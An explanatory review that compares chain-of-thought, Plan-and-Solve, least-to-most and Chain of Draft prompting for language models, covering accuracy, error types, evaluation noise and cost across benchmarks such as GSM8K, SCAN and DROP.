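# Chain-of-thought compared with decomposition and planning prompts: accuracy, wrong answers and cost

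## What the prompts ask for and how their errors are counted

A prompt is the text given to a language model, including the question, any instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. Its wording affects how often the model answers correctly. Since 2022, researchers have tested prompts that differ mainly in how much intermediate work the model writes before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning step by step, and Chain of Draft has it reason in very short notes. Plan-and-Solve and least-to-most prompting are both kinds of decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks before or while solving it. Plan-and-Solve has the model write a plan and then carry it out, while least-to-most has it break a problem into simpler questions and answer them in order. Comparisons usually set these prompts against a direct answer, which the model gives without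 written reasoning.

Written reasoning can help because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and everything it has written so far. Once a reply contains "144 pens", that number is part of the input for every later token, so the model no longer has to compute it internally as a step toward another result.

A wrong number becomes input to later steps in the same way. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), treats error propagation as the common weakness of sequential methods. Writing out the steps still improved accuracy. When Cobbe's team trained a 6-billion-parameter model to output only the final answer, its accuracy on math word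 problems fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent.

### Where step-by-step prompting came from

Researchers had already trained models to write out solutions when Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a prompt alone could make models do this. They used few-shot prompts, which contain several example questions with answers (a zero-shot prompt contains none). Ordinary few-shot examples give only the final answer, but Wei and colleagues added the reasoning before it. In one of their eight examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the answer works through 5 + 6 before giving 11.

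Their hardest test was GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Accuracy on it more than doubled for the largest models. Small models did not improve, and their reasoning was fluent but illogical.

Two control experiments from the same work tested why the method helps. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. When it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which added tokens but no content, accuracy was again close to the baseline. The gain seems to have depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer, which fits the explanation that the model uses those steps as input.

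Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Eight worked examples with reasoning did better, at 48.7 percent. Current models score far higher on these problems, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest, but nearly every later comparison uses one of these two prompts as its baseline.

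### One problem, five replies

In an invented problem, a shop has 24 boxes of 6 pens. It sells 44 pens and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does it fill?

A direct answer is the number alone:

> 25

The model has to get through a multiplication, a subtraction and a division without writing any of them. A chain-of-thought reply writes them all:

> 24 boxes of 6 pens make 144 pens. The shop sells 44, so 100 pens are left. Each bag holds 4 pens, and 100 / 4 = 25. The answer is 25.

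For Plan-and-Solve, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, replaced Kojima's sentence with a longer one that tells the model to "devise a plan to solve the problem" and then to carry it out step by step. Plan and solution arrive in a single reply:

> Plan: find the total number of pens, subtract the pens sold, divide what is left by the size of a bag. Solution: 24 × 6 = 144. 144 − 44 = 100. 100 / 4 = 25. The answer is 25.

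A related method, plan-and-execute, obtains the plan in one call to the model and carries it out in others.

Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced, works in two stages. The first call returns only a list of smaller questions:

> How many pens did the shop have? How many pens were left after the sale?

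A program then asks the model these questions one by one, ending with the original question. The model answers 144 to the first. The next prompt contains that question and its answer, and the model answers 100. The last prompt contains both earlier answers and the original question, and the model answers 25. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages, so the model listed and answered the questions in one reply.

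Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, keep the steps and cut the prose:

> 24 × 6 = 144; 144 − 44 = 100; 100 / 4 = 25. #### 25

The prompt tells the model to use at most five words per step, but nothing enforces the limit. Four hash marks precede the final answer so that a scoring program can find it.

All four of the longer routes contain the same three calculations. They differ in how much wording surrounds the calculations, whether a list of subtasks comes first, and whether each subtask gets its own call. Yang and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as implicit decomposition and least-to-most as explicit decomposition. The two differ little on a problem this small, but the distinction matters more when a problem has many parts or when the list of subtasks can be wrong.

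The number of calls depends on both the method and how the researchers ran it. Kojima and colleagues used a second call just to extract the answer. They sent back the problem and the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from the model's continuation. Wang and colleagues did the same.

| Prompt | Calls for the pens problem |
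|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought with worked examples | 1 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought, as Kojima and colleagues ran it | 2 (reasoning, then extraction) |
| Plan-and-Solve, as Wang and colleagues ran it | 2 (plan and solution, then extraction) |
| Plan-and-execute | 2 or more |
| Least-to-most | 4 (the list, then three questions), or 1 if merged |
| Chain of Draft | 1 |

### Counting right, wrong and unreadable answers

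Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and the wrong-answer rate is the share answered incorrectly. The two add up to 100 percent only if every reply contains an answer that the scoring program can read. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and its other 8 replies contain no readable answer. Its accuracy is 80 percent and its wrong-answer rate is 12 percent. An evaluator who leaves out those 8 replies will report an accuracy of 87 percent (80 of 92).

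Some prompts produce more unusable replies than others. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested ten zero-shot prompts on multiple-choice questions. A prompt that told the model to criticize its own answer sometimes produced several answers, and the researchers excluded those replies from scoring. Replies from the stronger models sometimes described more than one option as reasonable and did not choose one. A few replies reached the length limit, mostly because a small model had begun to repeat itself.

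Scoring programs also rely on rough rules to find the answer in a reply. The one that Kojima and colleagues wrote takes the first number it finds, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. Such details can change results a lot. In their tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the direct prompt scored 12.7 percent and chain-of-thought 54.8 with one extraction phrase, but 54.3 and 52.3 with another. The apparent benefit of reasoning was therefore 42 points with the first phrase and minus 2 with the second. Since guessing gets about half of such questions right, the score of 12.7 percent very likely reflects replies that the program could not read as yes or no. A model may also reason in writing even when the prompt requests a bare answer, so some evaluators begin the direct answer themselves and cut it off after a few words.

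The same gain in percentage points can remove very different shares of the errors. A prompt that raises accuracy from 90 to 95 percent cuts the errors per 100 questions from 10 to 5, or by half, while a rise from 50 to 55 percent cuts them from 50 to 45, or by a tenth. Likewise, a shorter prompt that lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent doubles the number of wrong answers. At high accuracy, mistakes in the benchmark itself also begin to matter. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that less than 2 percent of GSM8K problems were faulty, so for a model at 98 percent, some of the remaining errors may come from the problems themselves.

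The prompts also differ in cost and response time. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and writing takes most of the time. Xu and colleagues report output tokens and response time alongside accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 1.1 output tokens and 0.6 seconds for a direct answer, against 205 tokens and 4.2 seconds for chain-of-thought. Output tokens alone understate the cost and response time of methods that make several calls. In least-to-most prompting, each call resends the worked examples and all the answers so far, and must wait for the previous call to finish.

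### Noise, and why the questions should be the same

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that could have been asked, and another equally fair sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this sampling noise. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

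At 90 percent accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 3 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 96 percent. On the 1,319 GSM8K test problems that Wang and colleagues used, it runs from about 88.4 to 91.6. A rise from 90 to 95 percent could therefore easily be luck if measured on two separate sets of 100 questions, but not on two sets of 1,319. Many comparisons of prompts fall between these two cases. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems with five difficulty levels and answers that a program can check by exact match. Evaluators often use a subset of only 500 problems, MATH-500, for which the interval at 90 percent accuracy is about 2.6 points either way.

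Rerun noise is the variation in scores that remains when the questions stay the same. A model usually picks each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so a second run can reach a different answer. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten reasoning strategies 30 times each on one model. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77 percent of head-to-head runs. With one run of each, there was nearly a one-in-four chance that the better strategy would not win.

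Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most likely next token, did not reduce the spread. This raises doubts about the older studies. Kojima and colleagues ran their prompts once at temperature zero and called the zero-shot results deterministic, and Wang and colleagues also used temperature zero for their main results. It is hard to know now whether the models of 2022 varied as much from run to run. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can exaggerate the differences between questions. A question that the model gets right six times in ten can become one it always gets right, and a question it gets right four times in ten can become one it always misses.

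*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) found that on one coding benchmark, no number of reruns could narrow the interval around a score by more than 23 percent, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that rerun noise usually exceeds sampling noise and that averaging several runs is well worthwhile. These findings seem opposed because Zhou's figure is for a single score, while Wang's result is for the difference between two models on the same questions. Much of the sampling noise cancels in that difference, since models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong.

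Wang explains the cancellation with exams. A ten-point gap between two students means more if they sat the same exam, because otherwise the higher scorer's exam may have been easier. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over reruns as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

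The same reasoning applies to two prompts on one model, where overall scores can hide a difference. In the study by Hebenstreit et al., GPT-4 answered 198 questions with each of ten prompts, and all ten 95 percent intervals overlapped, from the best prompt down to the direct one. The prompts may still differ in accuracy, because all ten were tested on the same questions and a question-by-question comparison might have separated them.

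A comparison of two prompts starts by counting the questions that the new prompt fixes, meaning those only it gets right, and the questions it breaks, meaning those only the old prompt gets right. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 questions. Both methods get 7 right and both get 4 wrong. The new method fixes 8 and breaks 1, so accuracy rises from 40 to 75 percent. An exact test on the 9 changed answers gives the probability that chance alone would produce such an uneven split. The counts also distinguish gains that look the same in a results table. On 100 questions, a rise from 90 to 95 percent might come from 5 fixes and no breaks, or from 10 fixes and 5 breaks. In the second case, the new prompt removes all the old errors but introduces five new ones.

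## Least-to-most prompting on problems longer than the worked examples

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for cases where the model sees worked examples of two or three steps and then has to solve a longer problem. Their 2022 results are the strongest early evidence for decomposition. On two artificial tasks, least-to-most prompting solved most of the long problems that chain-of-thought got wrong, but it barely helped on math word problems. They mainly used code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, so the scores are out of date. The difference between the tasks still helps explain when splitting a problem is useful.

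### Joining last letters one word at a time

In the simplest task, the model gets a list of words and must join the last letter of each. "Think, machine, learning" should give "keg".

In the first stage of least-to-most prompting, the model turns the list into progressively longer lists: "think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning". GPT-3 made no mistakes at this on lists of up to 12 words, which is unsurprising because a one-line program could do it.

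In the second stage, the model solves these lists from shortest to longest. The prompt contains two worked examples. One takes "k" and "e" from "think, machine" and joins them into "ke". The other starts from that answer and, in abridged form, runs:

> "think, machine" gives "ke". "learning" ends in "g". "ke" and "g" make "keg".

Because each prompt includes the earlier answers, by the twelfth word the model only has to add one letter to a string of eleven.

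The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists as examples, but its answer for "think, machine, learning" did not build on the answer for the other list. It named all three letters and then joined them, so on a 12-word list the model had to join twelve letters in one step.

Zhou and colleagues tested 500 random lists at each length from 4 to 12 words. Few-shot prompting without reasoning scored zero at every length. The table gives the accuracy of the other two prompts and the accuracy per word that this implies.

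| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought (%) | Implied accuracy per word | Least-to-most (%) | Implied accuracy per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 0.958 | 94.0 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 0.940 | 88.4 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 0.917 | 83.0 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 0.912 | 76.4 | 0.973 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 0.909 | 74.0 | 0.975 |

The per-word figures assume that a list comes out right only if the model handles every word correctly, and that errors on different words are independent. If the accuracy per word is q, the model gets a list of n words right with probability qⁿ, so q is the nth root of the measured accuracy. For chain-of-thought on four words, the fourth root of 0.842 is 0.958. These assumptions are rough, but they separate the effect of having more words to get right from any drop in accuracy per word.

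Accuracy falls with length partly because longer lists give more chances for a mistake. If chain-of-thought had kept its four-word accuracy of 95.8 percent per word, it would have scored about 60 percent on 12-word lists. It scored 31.8 percent because its error rate per word also rose, from 4.2 to 9.1 percent. With least-to-most prompting, the error rate per word rose only from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Splitting the list therefore made errors rarer at every length and slowed their growth, though accuracy still fell as the lists grew. It removed about 62 percent of the wrong answers at both four and twelve words, cutting them from 15.8 to 6.0 percent of four-word lists and from 68.2 to 26.0 percent of twelve-word lists.

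### Where the letters went wrong

Zhou and colleagues show five failed chain-of-thought replies. In all five, the model correctly named the last letter of every word but then joined the letters wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it listed "n", "e", "s" and "n" but wrote "ness".

Least-to-most prompting makes each join shorter, but joining was still the main source of errors. A sample of 20 failures on the 12-word lists contained 19 joining errors, mostly dropped letters, and one wrong last letter. Joining errors carry over into later answers. In one failure, the model added "r" to "yett" and wrote "yettar", and every later answer for that list kept the extra "a". In 7 of 20 failures on 4-word lists, the model instead began the list as if it already had an earlier answer to extend. Adding two more worked examples removed this error.

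These failures suggest that least-to-most prompting helped partly because it used a better procedure. A chain-of-thought prompt could also build the string letter by letter within a single reply, but all the chain-of-thought prompts in the experiment joined the letters at the end, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from building the string gradually and how much from using separate calls.

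The longer least-to-most prompt, which also had to show how to split a list, does not explain the method's advantage on long lists. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave chain-of-thought eight examples instead of two. Its accuracy rose to 91.0 percent on 4-word lists, only 3 points behind least-to-most prompting with two examples. The extra short examples did little for 12-word lists, where chain-of-thought reached 38.4 percent, still about 36 points behind. Results also depended on the model. With the older code-davinci-001, both methods scored below 20 percent on 4-word lists and almost zero on 12-word lists.

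Least-to-most prompting needed many more calls to reach its higher accuracy. For a 12-word list, it used one call to split the problem and eleven to solve the growing lists, while chain-of-thought used a single call. The two worked examples for least-to-most came to 123 tokens, so sending them eleven times used about 1,350 tokens, not counting the earlier answers. The eight-example chain-of-thought prompt used 573 tokens once. Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, place least-to-most among the methods whose token use grows fastest, roughly with the number of steps multiplied by the number of examples.

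### Turning commands into actions

In the SCAN benchmark, a model translates commands in a tiny artificial language into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. "Around" means turning and acting four times, so "look around right thrice" becomes 24 actions. In the hardest version, the length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. Neural networks without built-in symbolic rules had generally failed this split, even with thousands of training examples.

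Zhou and colleagues did no training and put 14 short commands with their translations in the prompt. On the length split, least-to-most prompting reached 99.7 percent and chain-of-thought reached 16.2 percent. Prompting with examples that had no reasoning reached 16.7 percent, so chain-of-thought gave no benefit on this test.

Splitting a command makes each translation a small extension of an earlier one. For "look around right thrice and walk", the model lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk", then translates them in that order. Without the split, in one failed chain-of-thought reply, the model translated "look around right" as four turns followed by one look, instead of four pairs of a turn and a look. The prompt contained the correct pattern for "walk around left", but the model did not apply it to the new verb inside a longer command. With the split,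 the model has already translated "look right" as a turn and a look and only has to repeat that pair four times.

Several other features of the setup helped:

- **Extra examples.** The least-to-most prompts included eight further examples that showed how to split commands, and the chain-of-thought prompt did not. The full method therefore used 22 examples, although Zhou and colleagues give the figure as 14. The extra examples also contained information about the language, such as the fact that "look around right" builds on "look right".
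- **Full coverage of the language.** The researchers wrote the 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command. According to Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, SCAN has only 20 grammar rules and about 20 words, so 22 examples come close to one per rule.
- **Python notation.** The model wrote repeated actions as multiplications, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues did this to fit the prompts into the models' input limit of about 2,000 tokens. Both methods used the notation, so it does not explain the gap between them. It does shorten a 24-action answer to one brief expression, and so removes much of the length that made the test hard for earlier systems.

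The score shows only that the model could apply a complete set of demonstrated rules to longer commands when the prompts led it through them step by step. The model did not have to work out how to break the commands down.

Only 13 commands failed, and the model had split all of them correctly. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for example by writing nine repetitions instead of twelve (four times three). In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order. The older, weaker code-davinci-001 scored 60.7 percent, and 7 of its 20 sampled failures contained a bad split. For "run around left twice", it left out the step "run around left" and then repeated the action twice instead of eight times.

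Drozdov and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Zhou's, then tried the approach on more realistic sentences and found that it needed substantial changes. Ordinary sentences are harder to split, the knowledge for translating them may not fit in one prompt, and the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence. The researchers therefore built much of the splitting into the method, using a series of prompts to parse each sentence and keeping every subproblem as a complete sentence. A program also chose new worked examples for each input, between 4 and 35 of them on CFQ, a benchmark of questions that the model turns into database queries. This version reached 95 percent accuracy on CFQ and made about 45 percent fewer errors than the best earlier system.

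### Math word problems

On GSM8K the advantage nearly disappeared. Zhou and colleagues gave both methods a single worked example with two steps. They ran least-to-most prompting in its merged form, so this test measures the benefit of listing the questions first, not of making separate calls. The table gives accuracy by the number of steps in the expected solution.

| Steps in the solution | Chain-of-thought (%) | Least-to-most (%) |
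|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| 5 or more | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| All problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |

The overall gain of 1.5 points could be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval around a single score of 61 percent on the full test set of 1,319 problems is about 2.6 points either way. The 6-point gain on the longest problems fits the pattern from the other tasks, since these problems go furthest beyond the two-step example. Even on these problems, least-to-most prompting removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers, compared with more than half on the last-letter task.

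The gain disappeared when Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts, using several examples from the GSM8K training set, and ran the two stages separately. Least-to-most prompting scored 68.0 percent and chain-of-thought 68.6 percent. They point out that most test problems no longer needed more steps than the examples did.

In an early version of the chain-of-thought prompt for the same experiment, one of the four examples stopped a step too soon and gave the answer as 17 instead of 3. That prompt scored 62.8 percent, and correcting the example raised the score by almost 6 points. Compared with the faulty prompt, least-to-most prompting would have seemed to be 5 points ahead.

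The tasks differ mainly in how hard they are to split. A list of words can be split without understanding it, and SCAN commands follow a few fixed rules, but the main difficulty in a word problem is finding the right subquestions. Zhou and colleagues report that when a person wrote the split, the model solved almost all the GSM8K problems that least-to-most prompting had missed. The model could usually carry out the steps but did not always find them, and Yang and colleagues also warn that splits made by a model can be unstable or suboptimal. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model already solves a word problem one calculation at a time and reuses each result, so a list of subquestions helps less than it does on the last-letter task.

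Results on DROP, a benchmark of questions about short passages, fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested its numerical questions, most of which they consider easy to split. Least-to-most prompting scored 73.4 percent on football passages and 82.5 percent on the rest, compared with 59.6 and 74.8 percent for chain-of-thought. Of 20 failures they examined, 4 came from a bad split, 13 from a wrong answer to a subquestion, and 3 from mistakes in the benchmark. In one case the model misread a census figure of 2.18 percent as 5.82 before subtracting it from 100. A good split does not help if the model cannot answer the parts, and *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, a 2026 paper on question answering, found that splitting can hurt when the model lacks the intermediate facts.

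### Retests on newer models

On newer models, least-to-most prompting has little or no advantage over chain-of-thought. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on math and science benchmarks, using six models that included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They sampled many replies to each question and took the most common answer. With enough samples, chain-of-thought beat least-to-most prompting on all six models, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

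Least-to-most prompting was sometimes more accurate than chain-of-thought with a single reply, as it was for the small model LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues use an invented case to explain how this lead can reverse when the answer is chosen by a vote over many replies. Suppose least-to-most prompting gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, while chain-of-thought is right 30 percent of the time and spreads its errors over several answers. Least-to-most prompting is more accurate for one reply, but over many replies its most common answer is the wrong one, while chain-of-thought's is the right one.

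The strongest models in that study, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, gained little from either prompt. Given only the question, they scored within 0.1 points of their results with least-to-most prompting. One likely reason is that newer models often write out their reasoning without being asked, and sometimes even when told not to, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*.

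Least-to-most prompting did slightly better on a programming task. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) asked models to write formal specifications (precise statements of what a program does) for 700 short Java programs, then used a verification tool to check each specification against its program. All five models that received both prompts succeeded more often with least-to-most prompting.

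| Model | Chain-of-thought: verified (%) | Least-to-most: verified (%) | Chain-of-thought: failed (%) | Least-to-most: failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen-2.5-32B | 9.2 | 12.0 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 15.0 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.2 | 15.4 | 59.1 | 51.1 |

At a success rate of 15 percent on 700 programs, sampling noise is about 2.6 points either way, so most of these gains are too small to trust individually, although all five are in the same direction. Failure rates fell more clearly for some models. Claude's fell by 8 points, but its success rate rose by only 1.2 points because the tool left more of its specifications undecided. Least-to-most prompting also considerably raised the cost per task of GPT-4o, which was already expensive.

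The result can also depend heavily on the task, even when people decide how to split the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), least-to-most prompting narrowly beat chain-of-thought on one data-structure task and lost by a wide margin on another.

These retests provide little evidence about long problems, where the original advantage was largest. Liu and colleagues used benchmarks of ordinary exam-style questions, and the Java programs were small. Other work shows that length still causes errors. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models seven tasks, including last-letter joining, and increased the number of steps without changing the skill involved. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply. A few types of error caused most of the decline and became more common as problems grew, much as the error rate per word rose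 in the 2022 experiment. On a task with 50 steps, 79 percent of one model's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

Larger models can have similar trouble with simple lookups. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each had to find one item in a sequence. On a version with numbers, all three fell below 50 percent accuracy at 32 items and below 10 percent at 100, but on a version with letters they stayed above 65 percent even at 100. Least-to-most prompting might still help with long, mechanical problems of this kind, because each call covers only a small step, but its large gains on such problems come from experiments with GPT-3 models.

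## Plan-and-Solve prompting and the types of error it removes

Least-to-most prompting gained little on word problems, where the hard part is finding the right subquestions. Wang and colleagues told a GPT-3 model to think step by step on 100 word problems from GSM8K and sorted its 46 wrong answers into three types. They then wrote the Plan-and-Solve prompt to remove two of these types.

The pens problem from earlier (24 boxes of 6 pens, 44 pens sold, the rest packed in bags of 4) can illustrate all three. A model that takes the right steps but writes 24 × 6 = 134 makes a calculation error. A model that packs all 144 pens without subtracting the 44 sold makes a missing-step error. A model that treats the 44 pens sold as 44 boxes makes a misunderstanding error.

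Wei and colleagues had introduced these categories to classify their own chain-of-thought failures. As *Masked Thought* (2024) summarizes them, a calculator would fix an error of the first type and one added step would fix the second, but a misunderstanding needs substantial rewriting. Wei's team also had a category for steps that do not follow from earlier ones, which Wang's team counted as misunderstandings. Wang's third type therefore includes most errors that have no quick fix, not only misreadings.

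### The short and the long instruction

The short instruction begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and continues "let's carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step". It is meant to keep the model from skipping reasoning steps.

The longer version, PS+, also asks the model to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals", calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to arithmetic and common sense in those calculations. The first request is based on the theory that a model that overlooks a number will also skip the step that needs it.

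One of the published PS+ replies works out what a worker earned on the eighth day of a 15-day period. He averaged \$90 a day overall, \$87 over the first seven days and \$92 over the last seven. The model listed the three averages and wrote a four-line plan to total the first seven days, the last seven and all fifteen, then find the eighth. It calculated totals of \$609, \$644 and \$1,350, and subtracted the first two from the third to get the correct answer, \$97.

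Other plans did much less. For a problem about weekly sprints, the plan only restated the question. For one about leftover apples, the model planned to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, which would have given a negative answer. It then did the subtraction in the correct order. When Wang and colleagues checked 100 Plan-and-Solve replies, 10 contained no plan.

So the plan only loosely constrains the solution, which can help or hurt. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trained one add-on to a model to write plans and another to carry them out in a second pass. The second add-on sometimes drifted from the plan, and mistakes in early steps carried forward because the plan assumed that every step would succeed.

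### Results on GPT-3

Wang and colleagues tested the prompts on ten datasets, using text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. Six datasets contain math problems, two contain commonsense questions, and two contain mechanical tasks (joining the last letters of words, and tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it). The table shows accuracy on the math datasets. The few-shot column shows results for Wei and colleagues' method, which uses four to eight worked examples.

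| Dataset | Problems | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) | Plan-and-Solve (%) | PS+ (%) | Few-shot chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| AddSub | 395 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| AQuA | 254 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
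| Average | | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

"Let's think step by step" produced an average of 29.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. The short instruction cut this to 27.1, and PS+ cut it to 23.3, about a fifth fewer than the original. PS+ came within a percentage point of the few-shot prompt and requires no written examples.

The gains varied widely between datasets. PS+ removed more than half of the wrong answers on SingleEq and about half on MultiArith, but only 7 percent on GSM8K. The short instruction gained 1.8 points on GSM8K, which is less than the 95 percent margin of error of about 2.7 points on each score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain was smallest on GSM8K because its language is more complex, and their error counts fit that explanation.

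PS+ also did better than zero-shot chain-of-thought on the other four datasets, by between 1.6 points on StrategyQA and 10.4 on last letters. When the team sampled ten replies per question on GSM8K and SVAMP and took the most common answer, PS+ kept a lead of about 3 points on each. Voting itself added far more, about 14 points for zero-shot chain-of-thought on GSM8K, but it needed ten times as many replies.

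### Which errors went away

Wang and colleagues ran all three zero-shot prompts on the same 100 GSM8K problems and classified every wrong answer.

| Prompt | Wrong answers | Calculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| PS+ | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

Five of the seven errors that PS+ removed were missing steps and the other two were calculation errors. Misunderstandings stayed at 27, so their share of the errors rose from 59 to 69 percent. This is to be expected because the model bases its plan on its own reading of the problem. If it has taken 44 pens for 44 boxes, it will write a complete plan for the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues list the remaining misunderstandings among the method's limitations.

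These error counts are too small to be strong evidence. Even if PS+ removed five missing-step errors and introduced none, the most favorable way to get from 12 to 7, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by 7 points on this sample but by only 2.9 on the full test set, so the sample overstates the prompt's benefit. Wang and colleagues also found that replies containing a plan or a list of variables tended to have fewer calculation and missing-step errors. That correlation could partly reflect easier problems, on which a model may be more likely to write such replies.

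Misunderstanding is also the largest category in later counts. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, classified the answers GPT-3.5 got wrong when it solved 300 GSM8K problems with zero-shot chain-of-thought. By hand they counted 64 misunderstandings, 12 missing steps and 6 calculation errors. When GPT-3.5 sorted the answers, the counts were 54, 10 and 18. The threefold difference in calculation errors shows how blurred the boundaries between categories are, but misunderstanding is far ahead in both counts. *Scheherazade* (2024) chained GSM8K problems together to make them harder, and misunderstanding was again the largest category for both GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

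### Several wordings per dataset

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues list the wordings they tried on each dataset and the score for each. On all ten datasets, the PS+ score in the main results is the highest one listed. They tried three wordings on GSM8K, which scored 58.2, 58.7 and 59.3, and four on AQuA, which scored from 42.5 to 46.0. They tried only one on last letters.

Choosing the best of several prompts by their scores on the test questions favors prompts that scored well by chance. Two of the wordings differ only in whether they ask for "a plan" or "a complete plan" and in one other trivial word. The "a plan" wording scored 92.2 on AddSub and 88.3 on MultiArith, while the "a complete plan" wording scored 87.8 and 91.8. The word "complete" doesn't explain why the second wording did worse on one set of arithmetic problems and better on the other.

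The selection bias on the math sets seems modest, however. The "a plan" wording is in the lists for all six except AQuA. If it had been the only PS+ prompt, average accuracy on those five sets would have been 81.9 percent, compared with 82.7 for the chosen wordings and 76.7 for zero-shot chain-of-thought, so most of the gain does not depend on the selection.

On the other datasets, the label "PS+" covers different prompts. On last letters, the PS+ prompt is one sentence requesting a plan and a step-by-step solution, with none of the additions. On the coin task, the two simplest planning prompts scored 70.6 and 72.6 percent, far below the 96.8 percent for "Let's think step by step". Wang and colleagues reached 99.6 percent only with a prompt instructing the model to check, at every step, whether the person flips the coin and which side is now up. Much of that improvement comes from the prompt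 writer's explanation of how to solve the task.

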